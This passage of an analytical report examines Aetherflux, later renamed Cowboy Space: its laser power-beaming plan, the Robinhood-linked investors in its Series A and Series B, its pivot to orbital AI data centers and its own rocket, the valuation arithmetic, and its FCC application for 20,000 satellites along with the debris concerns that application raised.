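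The choice of a laser was contentious even among people who took space solar power seriously. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, consulted experts for *Space Solar Power for Global Decarbonization* (2024), and they leaned toward radio waves as more reliable and safer. Aetherflux accepted the laser's drawbacks so that it could start small.

Bhatt also defended the plan by saying it needed no scientific breakthrough. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *How a Robinhood co-founder launched a space-lasers startup*, that most of the parts for the first satellite were already on sale or were modified versions of parts that were. That made a demonstration plausible, though nobody had combined such parts into a working power supply. Aetherflux had raised $60 million by the time of the interview, in July 2025, and Bhatt said the full plan would take another "hundreds of millions, if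 not billions" of dollars. Asked for the percentage chance that it would work, he said "hopefully" and didn't give a number.

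## Jan Hammer, Index Ventures and the $50 million Series A

Aetherflux announced its $50 million Series A three months before Bhatt gave that answer. The venture firms Index Ventures and Interlagos led the round, according to Payload's *Aetherflux Raises $50M Series A*. Most of the investors the company named had backed Robinhood or worked there. Jan Hammer, the Index partner who publicly explained the investment, had known Bhatt for more than a decade.

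### Index's history with Robinhood

Neil Rimer cofounded Index in Geneva in 1996, according to his World Economic Forum biography. Index has invested in the workplace messaging service Slack, the banking app Revolut and the French AI company Mistral. Prakash (2024), in *The European VC wunderkind behind Mistral, Revolut and Slack*, reported that Index had just raised another $2.3 billion.

Hammer joined Index in 2010 after working at Morgan Stanley and the investment firm General Atlantic. He specializes in financial and data companies. According to his Index biography, his early investments include the payments company Adyen, which listed in 2018, and the money transfer company Wise, which listed in 2021. Web Summit's *Jan Hammer* also lists Fast, an online checkout startup that shut down in 2022 and doesn't appear in the Index biography. None of these companies makes satellites or power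 equipment.

Bhatt and Tenev say that 75 investors turned them down when they were raising Robinhood's first round. Index led that $3 million round, and Andreessen Horowitz also took part, as FinSMEs reported. In September 2014 Index led Robinhood's $13 million Series A. The actor Jared Leto also invested in that round, according to Robinhood's *A new way to invest, for a new generation* (2014). The venture firm New Enterprise Associates (NEA) led the next round of $50 million in May 2015, and Index invested again. That brought the total raised to $66 million, according to Kokalitcheva's *Robinhood, the app for no-commission stock trading, rakes in $50 million* (2015).

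Just before Robinhood's 2021 listing, Index held about 85 million of its shares and NEA about 75 million, according to the company's prospectus. At the listing price of $38, Index's stake was worth $3.2 billion and NEA's $2.8 billion, though their actual profit depended on when they sold. A disclosure by Index Ventures shows that one of its funds still held 70 million shares after the listing.

Both firms also helped rescue Robinhood in February 2021, during the GameStop crisis. NEA bought $75 million of the convertible notes described earlier, and Index bought $50 million. When Robinhood listed less than six months later, Index's notes and warrants were worth about $76 million, a paper gain of roughly $26 million.

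Hammer joined Robinhood's board in August 2014, in a seat that Series A shareholders had the right to fill. He left at the end of 2021 to concentrate on early-stage companies, according to Robinhood (2021).

### The wedding and the half-day visit

Hammer told the story of the Aetherflux investment in an essay for Index Ventures on April 2, 2025, the day the company announced the round. He went to Bhatt's wedding in 2015. Halfway through his speech, Bhatt said, only half joking, that "my next company after Robinhood will be a space company". He then found Hammer among the guests and told him, "And you will fund it," and everyone laughed.

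In May 2024, two months after Bhatt left his job at Robinhood, he invited Hammer to his home for coffee. Hammer was on his way to an Index dinner in San Francisco and had apparently planned a short stop. He stayed for half a day and almost missed the dinner. Bhatt explained the physics and the optics, then how the company would assemble and launch the system and get power to the right place.

Hammer had thought the business sounded "wildly complex", and he was struck by how methodically Bhatt broke it down. He wrote that Bhatt made it understandable "even to a generalist investor like me". That is good evidence that Bhatt had studied the business carefully, but weaker evidence that the plan would work, because a generalist can follow a clear explanation without being able to spot a mistake in it. Index had almost 11 months between the visit and the announcement to consult specialists, but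 Hammer doesn't mention any in the essay.

By the time of the announcement, Aetherflux had transmitted power in its laboratory and secured the Pentagon research funding, according to Via Satellite.

### Hammer's case for investing

Hammer's main argument for investing was Bhatt himself. He wrote that Bhatt had learned to anticipate problems, hire very good people and stay focused on the goal in difficult periods. Robinhood's outages and penalties fit poorly with the first claim, but Hammer described anticipating problems as something Bhatt had learned, and a director could have seen him learn it.

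Hammer had earlier described Bhatt's strengths differently. In Index Ventures' *Congrats to Robinhood on Today's IPO!* (2021), he called Bhatt and Tenev "perfectly complementary business partners" who brought "reason and emotion" and "ambition and pragmatism". If he was right, part of Robinhood's success came from the pairing, but Tenev joined Aetherflux only as an investor. Hammer's 2025 essay doesn't discuss who would now complement Bhatt as Tenev did.

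Hammer also liked the plan to use small satellites, each passing over the same place several times a day, instead of the giant structures proposed in the 1970s. Aetherflux would use standard solar panels and launch on SpaceX rockets that already flew every week, so he didn't think he was betting on unproven science.

Achal Upadhyaya, the founder of Interlagos, was more cautious about the technology. According to Verdict, he told Bloomberg that sending such a powerful laser beam from low orbit to Earth had "not been done in a consistent, useful way before". Both investors could be right, because a system built on established science and proven parts may still not work.

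Hammer pointed to the Department of Defense as a first customer and expected the market to widen later to multinational companies, shipping and eventually consumers. But he also admitted that he didn't yet know who the first customers would be, what the business would look like at scale or how quickly the constellation could grow. He was right to treat the first customers as uncertain, since the Pentagon had agreed to support a demonstration but not to buy power.

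He listed only commercial uncertainties. The essay doesn't estimate what the power would cost or mention energy losses or clouds blocking the laser.

Index's essay announcing the investment is partly an advertisement, so it would be unfair to read it as the firm's full analysis. But Index invested again in May 2026, after the company had turned to data centers, which suggests that confidence in Bhatt mattered more to the firm than the original design or customer.

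Hammer called the investment "a big bet". It was big for Aetherflux, whose only earlier funding was $10 million from Bhatt. But the whole $50 million round equaled only about 2% of the money Index had raised the previous summer, and Index shared the round with at least nine other investors.

### Who invested

The table lists the investors that Via Satellite and Verdict named. Bhatt confirmed that Index, NEA and Andreessen Horowitz were early investors in Robinhood, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Billionaire’s Solar Space Firm Raises $50 Million* (2025).

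| Investor | Who they are | Earlier connection to Robinhood |
|---|---|---|
| Index Ventures (co-lead) | Venture firm in London and San Francisco | Led the seed round and Series A; Hammer was a director |
| Interlagos (co-lead) | Young venture firm founded by former SpaceX employees | None known |
| Breakthrough Energy Ventures | Climate technology investor chaired by Bill Gates | None known |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Silicon Valley venture firm | Invested in the seed round |
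| NEA | Large American venture firm | Led the $50 million round in 2015; had a partner on the board |
| Vlad Tenev | Robinhood's chief executive | Cofounder |
| Dan Gallagher | Former SEC commissioner | Chief legal officer since 2020, and a director before that |
| Jared Leto | Actor | Invested in the Series A |
| François-Paul Journe | Watchmaker | None known |
| Laurent Journe | Private investor | None known |

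Six of the ten named investors had a connection to Robinhood. The startup didn't say how much each put in, so the six may have supplied most of the money or much less than half. Other, unnamed investors also took part.

### Private knowledge or loyalty

A former backer may know things about a founder that nobody else can find out. Hammer spent more than seven years on Robinhood's board, through the 2020 outages, the regulators' investigations and the GameStop crisis. In 2020 Robinhood paid about $1.15 million to lawyers for Bhatt and Tenev in connection with the SEC's investigation of order flow. Robinhood's filings don't show how Bhatt behaved under that pressure, whether he told the board bad news promptly or which of the founders fixed what, but a director was in a position to see all of this.

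This knowledge covers how Bhatt manages people and money, but not whether a satellite can keep a laser pointed at a ground station. It may also belong to particular people more than to their firms. NEA lists Andrew Schoen and Maanasi Garg as its team for Aetherflux, while its partners on Robinhood's board were first Kittu Kolluri and later Scott Sandell. Schoen and Garg could ask their colleagues about Bhatt, but what they learned would be secondhand.

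Index may also have had less flattering reasons to invest. Hammer is a friend of Bhatt's, and Robinhood had been enormously profitable for Index, at least on paper. People who have made a lot of money with someone tend to trust that person's next idea, whether the first success came from skill or luck. Venture firms also compete for good founders and like to be known for standing by them. Hammer's biography on the Index website opens with a quote from Bhatt and Tenev praising him for believing in them "from the very start", so turning Bhatt down would have been awkward.

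The overlap also makes the list of investors weaker evidence that Aetherflux's plan was sound than ten independent judgments would have been. Six of the ten knew Bhatt through Robinhood, so if that experience had given them too high an opinion of him, they could all have made the same mistake. Interlagos and Breakthrough Energy Ventures had no such history and knew more about rockets and energy, so their decision to invest is probably better evidence about the technology. As co-lead, Interlagos also had its own reasons to negotiate a good price.

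### What research says about repeat founders

*Relational venture capital financing of serial founders* (Bengtsson, 2013) found that about one in three founders who started a second company raised money from a previous backer. This was more likely when the venture firm had gathered more private information about the founder, and less likely when the new company was a poor fit with the firm's industry or region. Hammer's investment fits the first pattern, but he invested despite a poor industry fit, as a finance specialist backing a space company. Raising money from three early backers at once, as Bhatt did, is presumably even rarer.

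The most useful evidence on whether such investments do better comes from *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*, by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2009). They studied 8,753 founders of venture-backed American companies from 1986 to 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007, and adjusted for factors such as industry, year, location and the venture firm's experience.

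Founders who had already taken a company public had a 30.3% chance of succeeding again, compared with 21.8% for founders whose previous company had failed and 20.9% for first-time founders. Experience alone therefore made little difference, while a past success raised the chance of success by almost half.

Gompers and colleagues also found that companies did better overall when they had money from a firm that had backed the founder before, which suggests that private knowledge of a founder has some value. But when the founder had already succeeded, they found no evidence that having a former backer improved the odds further. A likely reason is that everyone can see when a company goes public. A former backer may know that a founder was excellent even though the company failed, but has less of an advantage in judging a founder whose success is widely known.

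Backing from a more experienced venture firm was also linked to success mainly among first-time founders. They had a 20.9% chance of success with a more experienced firm and 14.3% with a less experienced one. For previously successful founders, the figures were 32.2% and 31.6%. This evidence suggests that Bhatt's record at Robinhood counts in Aetherflux's favor, but that Index's reputation and its history with him add little.

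The 30% figure is not an estimate of Aetherflux's chance of success. Many of the companies in the study went public during the internet boom, when it was unusually easy. More than half of the later companies were also in the same industry as the founder's first, whereas Bhatt moved from a trading app to satellites. The researchers were partly measuring founders' ability to choose the right industry at the right time. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Skill at choosing an industry and a time could carry over to a new business, but building a spacecraft also takes technical knowledge.

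Gompers and colleagues argue that engineers, suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to a founder who has succeeded before, which improves the new company's chances even if the first success was partly luck. Aetherflux probably benefited from this when it recruited from SpaceX and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

*The effects of prior co‐investments on the performance of venture capitalist syndicates*, a study of 4,550 American startups between 1980 and 2017, found that startups were more likely to go public or be acquired the more often their investors had worked together, but only up to a point, after which the likelihood fell. Investors who know each other can presumably cooperate more easily, but may become less willing to challenge each other. Index, NEA and Andreessen Horowitz had invested together at least once before, in Robinhood, but that alone doesn't show whether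 they had passed the point where the likelihood starts to fall.

An investor can back a better founder and still do worse by paying too much. Based on the figures from Gompers and colleagues, an investor could justify paying about 45% more for a founder with a past success than for a first-time founder, assuming a success would be worth the same in either case. Above that price, the investor would do better on average with the first-time founder. Nahata (2019), in *Success is good but failure is not so bad either*, found that previously successful founders got higher valuations and the best contract terms, but that startups with repeat founders performed worse. The second finding conflicts with Gompers and colleagues and would make a higher price harder to justify. Aetherflux doesn't appear to have published a valuation for its Series A, so outsiders can't tell how much extra, if anything,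 the investors paid for Bhatt's record.

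## The turn to AI computing and the $275 million Series B

On December 9, 2025, eight months after its Series A, Aetherflux said it would also use the solar power it hoped to collect in orbit to run AI chips there. It planned to launch a satellite carrying the chips in the first quarter of 2027, in a project called Galactic Brain. Five months after the announcement, the company had made AI computing its main business, decided to build its own rocket, changed its name to Cowboy Space and raised $275 million.

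### Galactic Brain

The main argument for Galactic Brain was speed. Aetherflux (2025) said in its press release that a new data center on Earth takes five to eight years because the developer has to secure land, get a utility connection and then put up the building. Bhatt said the project "puts the sunlight next to the silicon and skips the power grid entirely". Aetherflux was giving itself about 15 months, but the comparison favored the satellite because that schedule was for one spacecraft with a handful of chips, while a large AI data center has tens of thousands.

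Aetherflux gave few details of the design beyond continuous solar power and radiative cooling, according to ISS Tracker's *Space-based solar power startup Aetherflux enters orbital data center race*, a copy of a SpaceNews report. The company still described its aim as "building an American power grid in space". The grid's first two uses were to be AI computing and sending power to "contested environments", such as military bases with vulnerable supply lines. Aetherflux called power beaming "foundational" to the data center plan, Dinner reported in *Startup announces 'Galactic Brain' project to put AI data centers in orbit* (2025). It also expected beamed power to be "dramatically more reliable" than solar power on the ground, which is surprising because thick cloud can block the laser.

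By January 2026 Bhatt was describing the Pentagon as the main customer in the near term and orbital data centers as the larger market later, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Baiju Bhatt left Robinhood to build a space-based solar power grid* (2026). He wanted a satellite with 10 to 20 kilowatts of power and eight to ten linked GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. That would be enough to host a model and answer requests. He acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to connect 100,000 GPUs in orbit.

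Bhatt also hoped to have gigawatts of power in orbit within a decade. One gigawatt would take 50,000 to 100,000 satellites of the size he was describing, so they would have to become much larger. He compared the work to selling business software "on absolute hard mode". The company had about 30 employees at the time, only a few more than the previous summer.

According to OODA Loop's *Space data center company Aetherflux reportedly raising Series B funding*, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that Aetherflux was in talks to raise $250 million to $300 million at a $2 billion valuation, in a round led by Index. In April the company appointed Brad Koenig, a former Goldman Sachs partner who had worked on the US government's chip subsidies, to its advisory board. Dan Gallagher, the Robinhood legal chief who had invested in the Series A, was already an adviser. Aetherflux's announcement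 of Koenig's appointment described the company as an "orbital energy infrastructure company" in the first sentence and as the builder of an "orbital compute network" in the last paragraph.

### The new name and the rocket

On May 11, 2026, the company announced its new name, the funding round and the rocket. Each rocket's upper stage would become a one-megawatt data center in orbit, according to Cowboy Space's *Funding for the company formerly known as Aetherflux* (2026). That is 50 to 100 times the power of the satellite Bhatt had described in January. The data center would run about 800 GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cowboy Space raises $275M to build orbital AI data centers* (2026). That is one GPU for every 1.25 kilowatts, so the power needed per chip had hardly changed since January.

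The company still planned to test the laser. Bhatt told SpaceNews that the test satellite was "a building block" and that the company eventually meant to use the power in orbit, for AI. In the thirteen months since the 2025 pitch, beaming power to Earth had gone from being the whole business to being a technology demonstration on the way to a different product.

Some of the work on the laser is still useful for that product. A data center in orbit needs solar panels, batteries, cooling and a way to send out its results. The company's plans now included "optical data transmission", according to a post quoted in *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers*. Sending data by laser requires precise aiming, as power beaming does, but far less light, because the receiver only has to detect the signal.

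Cowboy Space also kept the name Galactic Brain for its first data center satellite, still due in early 2027. The satellite would use Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin modules, each combining a central processor with two Rubin GPUs. Cowboy Space didn't expect to fly its own rocket until the end of 2028, so the satellite would have to launch on someone else's. Nvidia was a collaborator, but Cowboy Space did not list it as an investor.

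Cowboy Space's published reason for building its own rocket was weight, since the upper stage reaches orbit anyway and its tanks and walls can hold the computers and help to radiate their heat. Launch companies usually sell a ride and keep control of the rocket's design, so a customer who wants to turn the upper stage into a data center would need either a very close partnership with one of them or a rocket of its own. Bhatt chose to build a rocket and told SpaceNews, "We're building everything in-house".

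A shortage of affordable launches is another reason. Forethought puts the current price at $1,500 a kilogram. Cowboy Space wants its rocket to carry 20,000 to 25,000 kilograms. Launching that much at the current price would cost $30 million to $38 million, and a thousand such launches would cost at least $30 billion. Cowboy Space would also have to find someone with that many launches to sell. SpaceX launches more than anyone else, but it wants to build orbital data centers itself, so Cowboy Space would be depending on a competitor.

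Cowboy Space's rival Starcloud has the same problem. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that Starcloud plans to use SpaceX's much larger Starship, and that its main difficulty is booking launches once the Falcon 9 rocket retires in 2028. But a shortage of launches doesn't show that a new company can supply them more cheaply. Cowboy Space still has to pay for factories, engines and test flights, and it has nothing to launch on its own rocket before late 2028. In May it did not disclose how it would reach the number of flights it needs.

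The decision seems to have developed over time. The company "gradually added launch rockets to its strategy", according to Washington Technology's *Cowboy Space, Darkhive detail their Series B rounds* (2026). By May its staff included people developing engines in Los Angeles; Tyler Grinnell, a former director of launch operations at SpaceX; and Warren Lamont, who had led engine and booster development at Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. In January Bhatt had described comparing the purchase price of each satellite component with the raw cost of making it, to decide whether to make it in-house. The same reasoning may have applied to launch, which was possibly the most expensive item the company had to buy.

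### Better engineering or investors' enthusiasm

A less flattering explanation for the change of plan is that Aetherflux followed investors' interest in AI. SiliconANGLE wrote that the company "pivoted" ahead of its funding round, and the timing fits that explanation. In the fall of 2025, Bezos suggested that data centers in space could arrive in the 2030s. In November, Google announced a project with the satellite company Planet Labs to launch AI chips in 2027, according to Payload's *Orbital data and niche markets give space solar a new shimmer*. Two days before Aetherflux's announcement, Elon Musk predicted that satellites would be the cheapest way to run AI within three years.

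Bhatt acknowledged this influence in the January interview, crediting Bezos with stirring up mainstream interest in orbital data centers, which led investors and operators to argue that they could happen within five years. By May, SpaceNews took the $275 million raised by a company with no satellites in orbit as a sign of "massive investor appetite."

But the new plan also fixes the worst problems of the old one. By Henri Barde's figures from the section on power beaming, a square meter of panel in orbit makes about 410 watts, but only about 80 would reach a customer on the ground. Chips on the satellite could use nearly all of the 410. Clouds also matter much less, because the satellite sends down data, which can travel by radio or wait for a clear sky.

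Computing also sells for much more than electricity, which gives a founder a reason to prefer it. Suppose a satellite has one megawatt of power, a customer on the ground is always in range, and the laser system delivers a fifth of the power. The satellite would deliver about 1.75 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $175,000 at 10 cents each. A remote military base might pay ten times as much, or $1.75 million. If the same satellite instead ran 800 GPUs and rented them at $2 an hour each, it would earn about $14 million a year. Cowboy Space would have to buy the chips out of that and replace them as they failed or became outdated, so the profit might still be small or negative.

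Yet none of this was new in December 2025. Bhatt knew about the losses in a laser system when he founded the company, and a GPU was already worth more than the electricity it used. The engineering makes the new plan more attractive than the old one, but he probably changed it when he did because of the surge of interest in AI data centers.

That interest came from possible customers as well as investors, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. A few days before the Series B, the AI company Anthropic expressed interest in using SpaceX's proposed orbital data centers, SpaceNews reported. Bhatt was also under less pressure to please investors than most founders, since his Robinhood shares were worth more than ten times what Cowboy Space had raised. If he had only wanted to benefit from the excitement, he could have put chips on a satellite and bought a launch, as Starcloud did. Building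 a rocket makes the plan slower and riskier, although a more ambitious plan also makes it easier to ask for a higher valuation.

Overview Energy, the solar startup that the Air Force hired for a study, responded to AI's demand for power without changing its plan to send power to the ground. It agreed to supply up to one gigawatt to Meta's data centers as early as 2030, according to SpaceNews. So Aetherflux could have sought AI customers and remained a power company, but it would have had to solve the problem of getting the power to the ground.

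### The Series B investors

Index Ventures led the $275 million round. The new investors were IVP, Blossom Capital and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large contractor to the US government. The earlier investors who returned were Breakthrough Energy Ventures, Construct Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, NEA, Interlagos and Bhatt. The company did not disclose how much each investor put in.

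IVP is a California venture firm that mostly invests in later rounds. It can therefore keep supporting a company that will need much more money, and it has experience with companies approaching a stock market listing. It also invested in Robinhood in 2020.

Blossom Capital, a London firm, has ties to both Index and Robinhood. According to *Blossom Capital’s latest funding round showcases jump in U.S. investment* (Kahn, 2020), Blossom's founder, Ophelia Brown, helped oversee the investment in Robinhood while she worked at Index. Tenev reportedly invested in Blossom's first fund. Another partner, Imran Ghory, also came from Index.

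Cowboy Space is an unusual investment for Blossom by the standards it described in 2020. Lewin (2020), in *Inside Blossom, the venture capital fund*, reported that the fund made only four or five investments a year, preferred to be a startup's first big investor and looked for companies that could be worth more than $10 billion. Its partners also gave each company a lot of help with hiring and fundraising. Blossom invested in Cowboy Space in the company's second large round. If the company's value grew from $2 billion to $10 billion, Blossom would make at most five times its money, and less once later rounds had diluted its stake.

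SAIC probably brings the most useful connections for selling to the government. Its venture arm invests in technology with both commercial and national security uses, according to Washington Technology's *SAIC backs satellite bus design startup* (2024). When it invested in that startup, Proteus, it also formed a partnership to develop space systems for SAIC's government clients. The venture arm had earlier backed the software company Morpheus Data, which SAIC later bought. SAIC could therefore help Cowboy Space find military customers for its computing, or for power beaming if the laser works, but neither company announced a contract with the investment. SAIC has no known earlier tie to Index or Robinhood.

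Among the earlier backers, Interlagos invested again but didn't co-lead this time. Its decision is the most informative about the rocket because its founders spent years at SpaceX. Breakthrough Energy Ventures also invested again, even though clean power for Earth was no longer the main product. The announcement doesn't list Tenev, Gallagher, Leto or the two Journes. They may not have invested in this round, or may have invested amounts too small to mention.

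The company had changed its product, main customers and name, but five of the nine investors it named besides Bhatt had a connection to Robinhood, his first success. Index, NEA, Andreessen Horowitz and IVP had all invested in Robinhood, and Blossom's founder had worked on Index's investment in it.

### How the investors explained it

Jan Hammer's reasons for investing changed along with the plan. In his 2025 essay for Index Ventures, he wrote about the difficulty of storing electricity and getting it to ships, remote bases and disaster areas, but didn't mention AI. In May 2026 he said Cowboy Space was building "at exactly the right moment", because demand for AI computing and energy was beginning to exceed what infrastructure on the ground could support.

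The bigger change was in how much risk Hammer would accept. In 2025 he liked that Aetherflux would rely on existing hardware and SpaceX's regular launches, calling it "a plan grounded in reality". A year later Index led a round for a company that intended to design its own rocket, upper stage and computing platform as a single system. In his comment in the May announcement, Hammer didn't address how much harder that would be.

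Hammer's confidence in Bhatt stayed the same. In 2025 he described the investment as a bet "on a founder we know and trust". In 2026 he cited Bhatt's "lifelong passion for physics" and his record of rethinking "massive markets from first principles", which can only refer to Robinhood. This is a reasonable argument for backing Bhatt in general, but it would have applied equally well to the old plan.

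On its web page *Cowboy Space Corporation*, IVP said it expected access to power to become "as important to AI as access to chips" and liked the combination of energy, computing and launch in one system. It called the idea "both ambitious and timely" and said Bhatt's team had the technical depth to carry it out.

IVP and Hammer both relied on the claim that infrastructure on Earth can't keep up with AI. Even if that is true, it may not help Cowboy Space much, because gas turbines and new grid connections could ease a power shortage before 2029, when the company might have its first few satellites of its own design in orbit. The investors need the shortage to last, or computing in orbit to be cheaper even without one. In their short statements, neither investor estimated costs or gave a date by which orbital computing should outcompete data centers on Earth.

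### What the investors paid

The Series B investors bought 13.75% of the company if the $2 billion valuation includes the new money, and about 12.1% if it doesn't. The existing shares were worth $1.725 billion in the first case and $2 billion in the second, so the investors paid about 16% more per share if the valuation excludes the new money.

The reports slightly favor the first reading. Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Rebrands as Cowboy Space, Expanding Plans to In-Orbit Compute and Launch* says the round "values the company at $2 billion", and Washington Technology uses almost the same words. That wording suggests the value once the round is complete, but both may simply have reworded the press release, which says "at a $2B valuation". Fenwick, the law firm that represented Cowboy Space in the deal and must have known the answer, used the same phrase as the company. The more likely figure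 is 13.75%, but nobody has confirmed it.

The company and its investors also appear to have settled the price early. The Wall Street Journal reported the $2 billion figure in March, and the $275 million the company eventually raised is exactly the middle of the range in that report. The company announced its rocket only in May, but the investors probably knew about it during the talks, given the engineers the company had already hired. If they didn't, they agreed to the same price for a much more expensive plan.

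### When an existing investor sets the price

As lead investor, Index negotiated a price for new shares in a company it already partly owned. It had better information than an outsider because it had been able to follow Aetherflux's spending, and how well the company kept to its schedule, for 13 months. Its decision to lead again is therefore a good sign about the company's progress, or at least about how Index saw it.

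But an existing shareholder has less reason to bargain hard. Suppose the investors priced the company at $1.725 billion before the round, but it was really worth $1 billion. Their $275 million makes it worth $1.275 billion, so the 13.75% they bought is worth about $175 million. They have lost about $100 million, and the existing shareholders have gained it.

Suppose one investor supplied 40% of the new money. A newcomer would lose $40 million. An investor that already owned 10% of the company would get $10 million back through its old shares, so it would lose only $30 million. An investor whose share of the round matches its existing share of the company loses nothing by overpaying, because its old shares gain as much as its new ones lose. Neither Index's existing stake nor its share of the round is public. Lead investors usually take a larger share of the round than they already hold of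 the company, so Index probably still had some reason to keep the price down.

A higher price also makes a venture firm's earlier investment look better. Firms regularly tell their own investors what their holdings are worth, usually based on the latest round. Aetherflux never published its Series A valuation, but if investors in that round paid $50 million for 20% of the company, it was worth $250 million at the time. At $1.725 billion, each Series A share would have become almost seven times as valuable in 13 months. Index could report that gain when raising its next fund, even though it had received no cash.

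IVP, Blossom and SAIC provided a check on the price, since they had no earlier shares that would gain from overpaying and could have refused to invest at $2 billion. A new lead investor would have been a stronger check, because it would have had to work out its own price instead of accepting or rejecting Index's. No report on the round mentions whether another firm offered to lead it. Index may have moved quickly to keep competitors out, or outsiders may have been unwilling to pay as much.

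### The missing $30 million

The amounts that Cowboy Space has announced don't add up to the total it has given.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bhatt's own money before the Series A | $10 million |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million |
| Series B, May 2026 | $275 million |
| Sum of the announced amounts | $335 million |
| Total Bhatt gave SpaceNews in May 2026 | about $365 million |
| Unexplained | about $30 million |

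SiliconANGLE reported $355 million in "total outside funding". Adding Bhatt's first $10 million gives the same $365 million, so rounding is unlikely to explain the difference. But both totals probably came from the company, so they don't confirm each other.

Construct Capital may be part of the explanation. The company listed it as an existing investor in May 2026, but the reports on the Series A didn't name it. The firm invests in industries such as manufacturing and transportation, usually in a seed round or Series A, according to Oficina Nacional de Emprendimiento's *Construct Capital*, an entry in a Spanish government startup directory. It may have been one of the unnamed investors in the Series A, in which case the $50 million already includes its money. It may instead have invested between the two rounds, in a raise the company didn't announce.

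Startups often do this, either by selling more shares on the terms of the last round or by borrowing through convertible notes, as Robinhood did during the GameStop crisis. Bhatt could also have put in more of his own money, although SiliconANGLE described the funding as coming from outside. Some companies also count loans or government grants in their totals, and Aetherflux had Pentagon research funding.

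The extra money most likely arrived after the summer of 2025. The Series A was the company's first outside investment, according to Payload. In July 2025 the company's total funding was still $60 million, the sum of the Series A and Bhatt's $10 million. If outside investors did put in another $30 million, they probably did so while the company was turning from power beaming to AI computing, perhaps at a much lower price than the Series B investors paid.

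## The license application and the first satellite, May to December 2026

Cowboy Space applied for a license to operate Stampede the same week it announced its Series B. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) gives the filing date as May 11, the day of the funding announcement, but SpaceNews' *Cowboy files plans for up to 20,000 orbital data centers* and Forrester give May 14. The company had probably started preparing the application by March 23, the date in its file number. That date seems to be when an applicant opens a file, because another company's application in the same notice has a number dated 16 days before its filing. The Wall Street Journal also reported on Cowboy Space's funding talks in March.

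Bhatt and his affiliates hold about 65% of the company's voting stock, according to SpaceNews' account of the application. He can win an ordinary shareholder vote even if every venture firm opposes him, although investors often negotiate vetoes over major decisions such as a sale. If some of his shares carry extra votes, his financial stake may be smaller than his voting power, as it is at Robinhood.

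### What the company asked for

The application covers up to 20,000 satellites at altitudes of 700 to 1,000 kilometers. SpaceX had launched just over 10,000 satellites for its Starlink internet service by 2026, according to a petition on orbital data centers by the environmental law group Earthjustice.

Cowboy Space's chief operating officer, Yaffe, presented slides on the plan to one FCC commissioner and another commissioner's staff on June 18 (Yaffe, 2026). The company had about 45 employees at the time. Each one-megawatt satellite would have 792 GPUs and 60-meter solar wings. Eleven of Nvidia's standard 72-GPU racks hold 792 GPUs, so the design may use those racks, though Yaffe described it as "hardware agnostic". At the 410 watts per square meter used earlier for a good panel in orbit, one megawatt requires about 2,400 square meters of panel, roughly the area of the International Space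 Station's original solar arrays. The full constellation would have 20 gigawatts of power and almost 16 million GPUs.

Yaffe's slides also gave the time needed to start operating a data center as "years" on the ground and "weeks" in orbit. He listed permits among the steps on the ground but not in orbit, although he needed a permit from the agency he was addressing.

The satellites would send data to each other and to the ground mainly by laser. Radio would be a backup for tracking and commands, for example just after launch, at the end of a satellite's life or in an emergency. Stampede falls under the FCC because of this backup link, since the FCC licenses radio but not laser signals. The company asked for two bands, 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz for signals to the ground and 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz for signals to the satellites. It would use narrow channels of 1 to 10 megahertz within them, according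 to New Space Economy's *Cowboy Space Seeks FCC Approval for Stampede Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The company promised not to interfere with other users and asked for no protection from their signals.

Cowboy Space told the FCC that it had not finished designing the satellites and would need to modify the license before starting service. The technical form describes only four representative satellites, at 830 to 860 kilometers, each with an expected life of five years. If the FCC granted the license now, it would therefore approve the constellation before it could examine the final satellite design.

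The application covers neither the rocket, which mainly needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, nor a power-beaming constellation. SpaceNews reported that, as of May, the company had not yet asked the FCC for permission to operate such a constellation.

### The deadlines it wants to avoid

A company that gets an FCC license for a constellation normally has to launch half of its satellites within six years and the rest within three more. It also has to post a bond, which it can forfeit if it misses the deadlines. Cowboy Space asked the FCC to waive both requirements.

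The company had little choice. If the FCC had granted the license at the end of 2026, 10,000 satellites would have been due by the end of 2032. The company doesn't expect to launch the first until late 2028, and each rocket would carry one, so meeting that deadline would have required about seven launches a day for four years.

According to Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services*, the company argued that the deadlines exist to stop companies from hoarding radio frequencies. Stampede would use hardly any, so the company said it should be free to "flexibly scale its operations over time to respond to market demand". It made a similar argument for skipping the FCC's processing round, in which the agency considers competing requests for the same frequencies together. It said that a few narrow backup channels wouldn't keep anyone else out.

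That is a good argument about radio, but satellites also take up room in orbit. Without deadlines, Cowboy Space could hold permission for 20,000 satellites for years while launching very few, and other operators would have to plan around a constellation that might never exist. New Space Economy points out that early permission can also help a company raise money, which gives it a reason to ask for more satellites than it will soon need.

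The company also told the FCC that it could start commercial service with a single satellite. That supports its case against a fixed schedule but weakens the case for requesting 20,000 satellites at once. It could have applied for a few hundred, then applied for more after showing that they worked.

### Debris, reentry and astronomy

In July, the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works to keep space safe and usable, asked the FCC to approve the constellation in phases, with each expansion depending on how the earlier satellites had performed (*SWF Filing*, 2026). It also asked the agency to deny or postpone all the waivers until Cowboy Space supplied enough technical detail to assess the risks of the whole constellation. The foundation had made similar objections to other companies' orbital data centers, but it added that Cowboy Space had never operated a constellation of any size.

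The foundation's main concern is that the usual safety limits apply to each satellite separately. A risk that is acceptable for one satellite can become serious when a company repeats it 20,000 times. There were about 16,000 active satellites in low Earth orbit when the foundation wrote, so Stampede alone would more than double the number. Cowboy Space promised to meet the first two limits below, and the third is a standard limit that the foundation cited. The totals assume that every satellite only just meets these limits.

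| Risk for one satellite | Limit | Expected total for 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Small debris disables it, so it can't leave orbit | 1 in 100 | 200 stranded satellites |
| It hits a large object | 1 in 1,000 | 20 collisions |
| Its falling debris injures or kills someone | 1 in 10,000 | 2 casualties |

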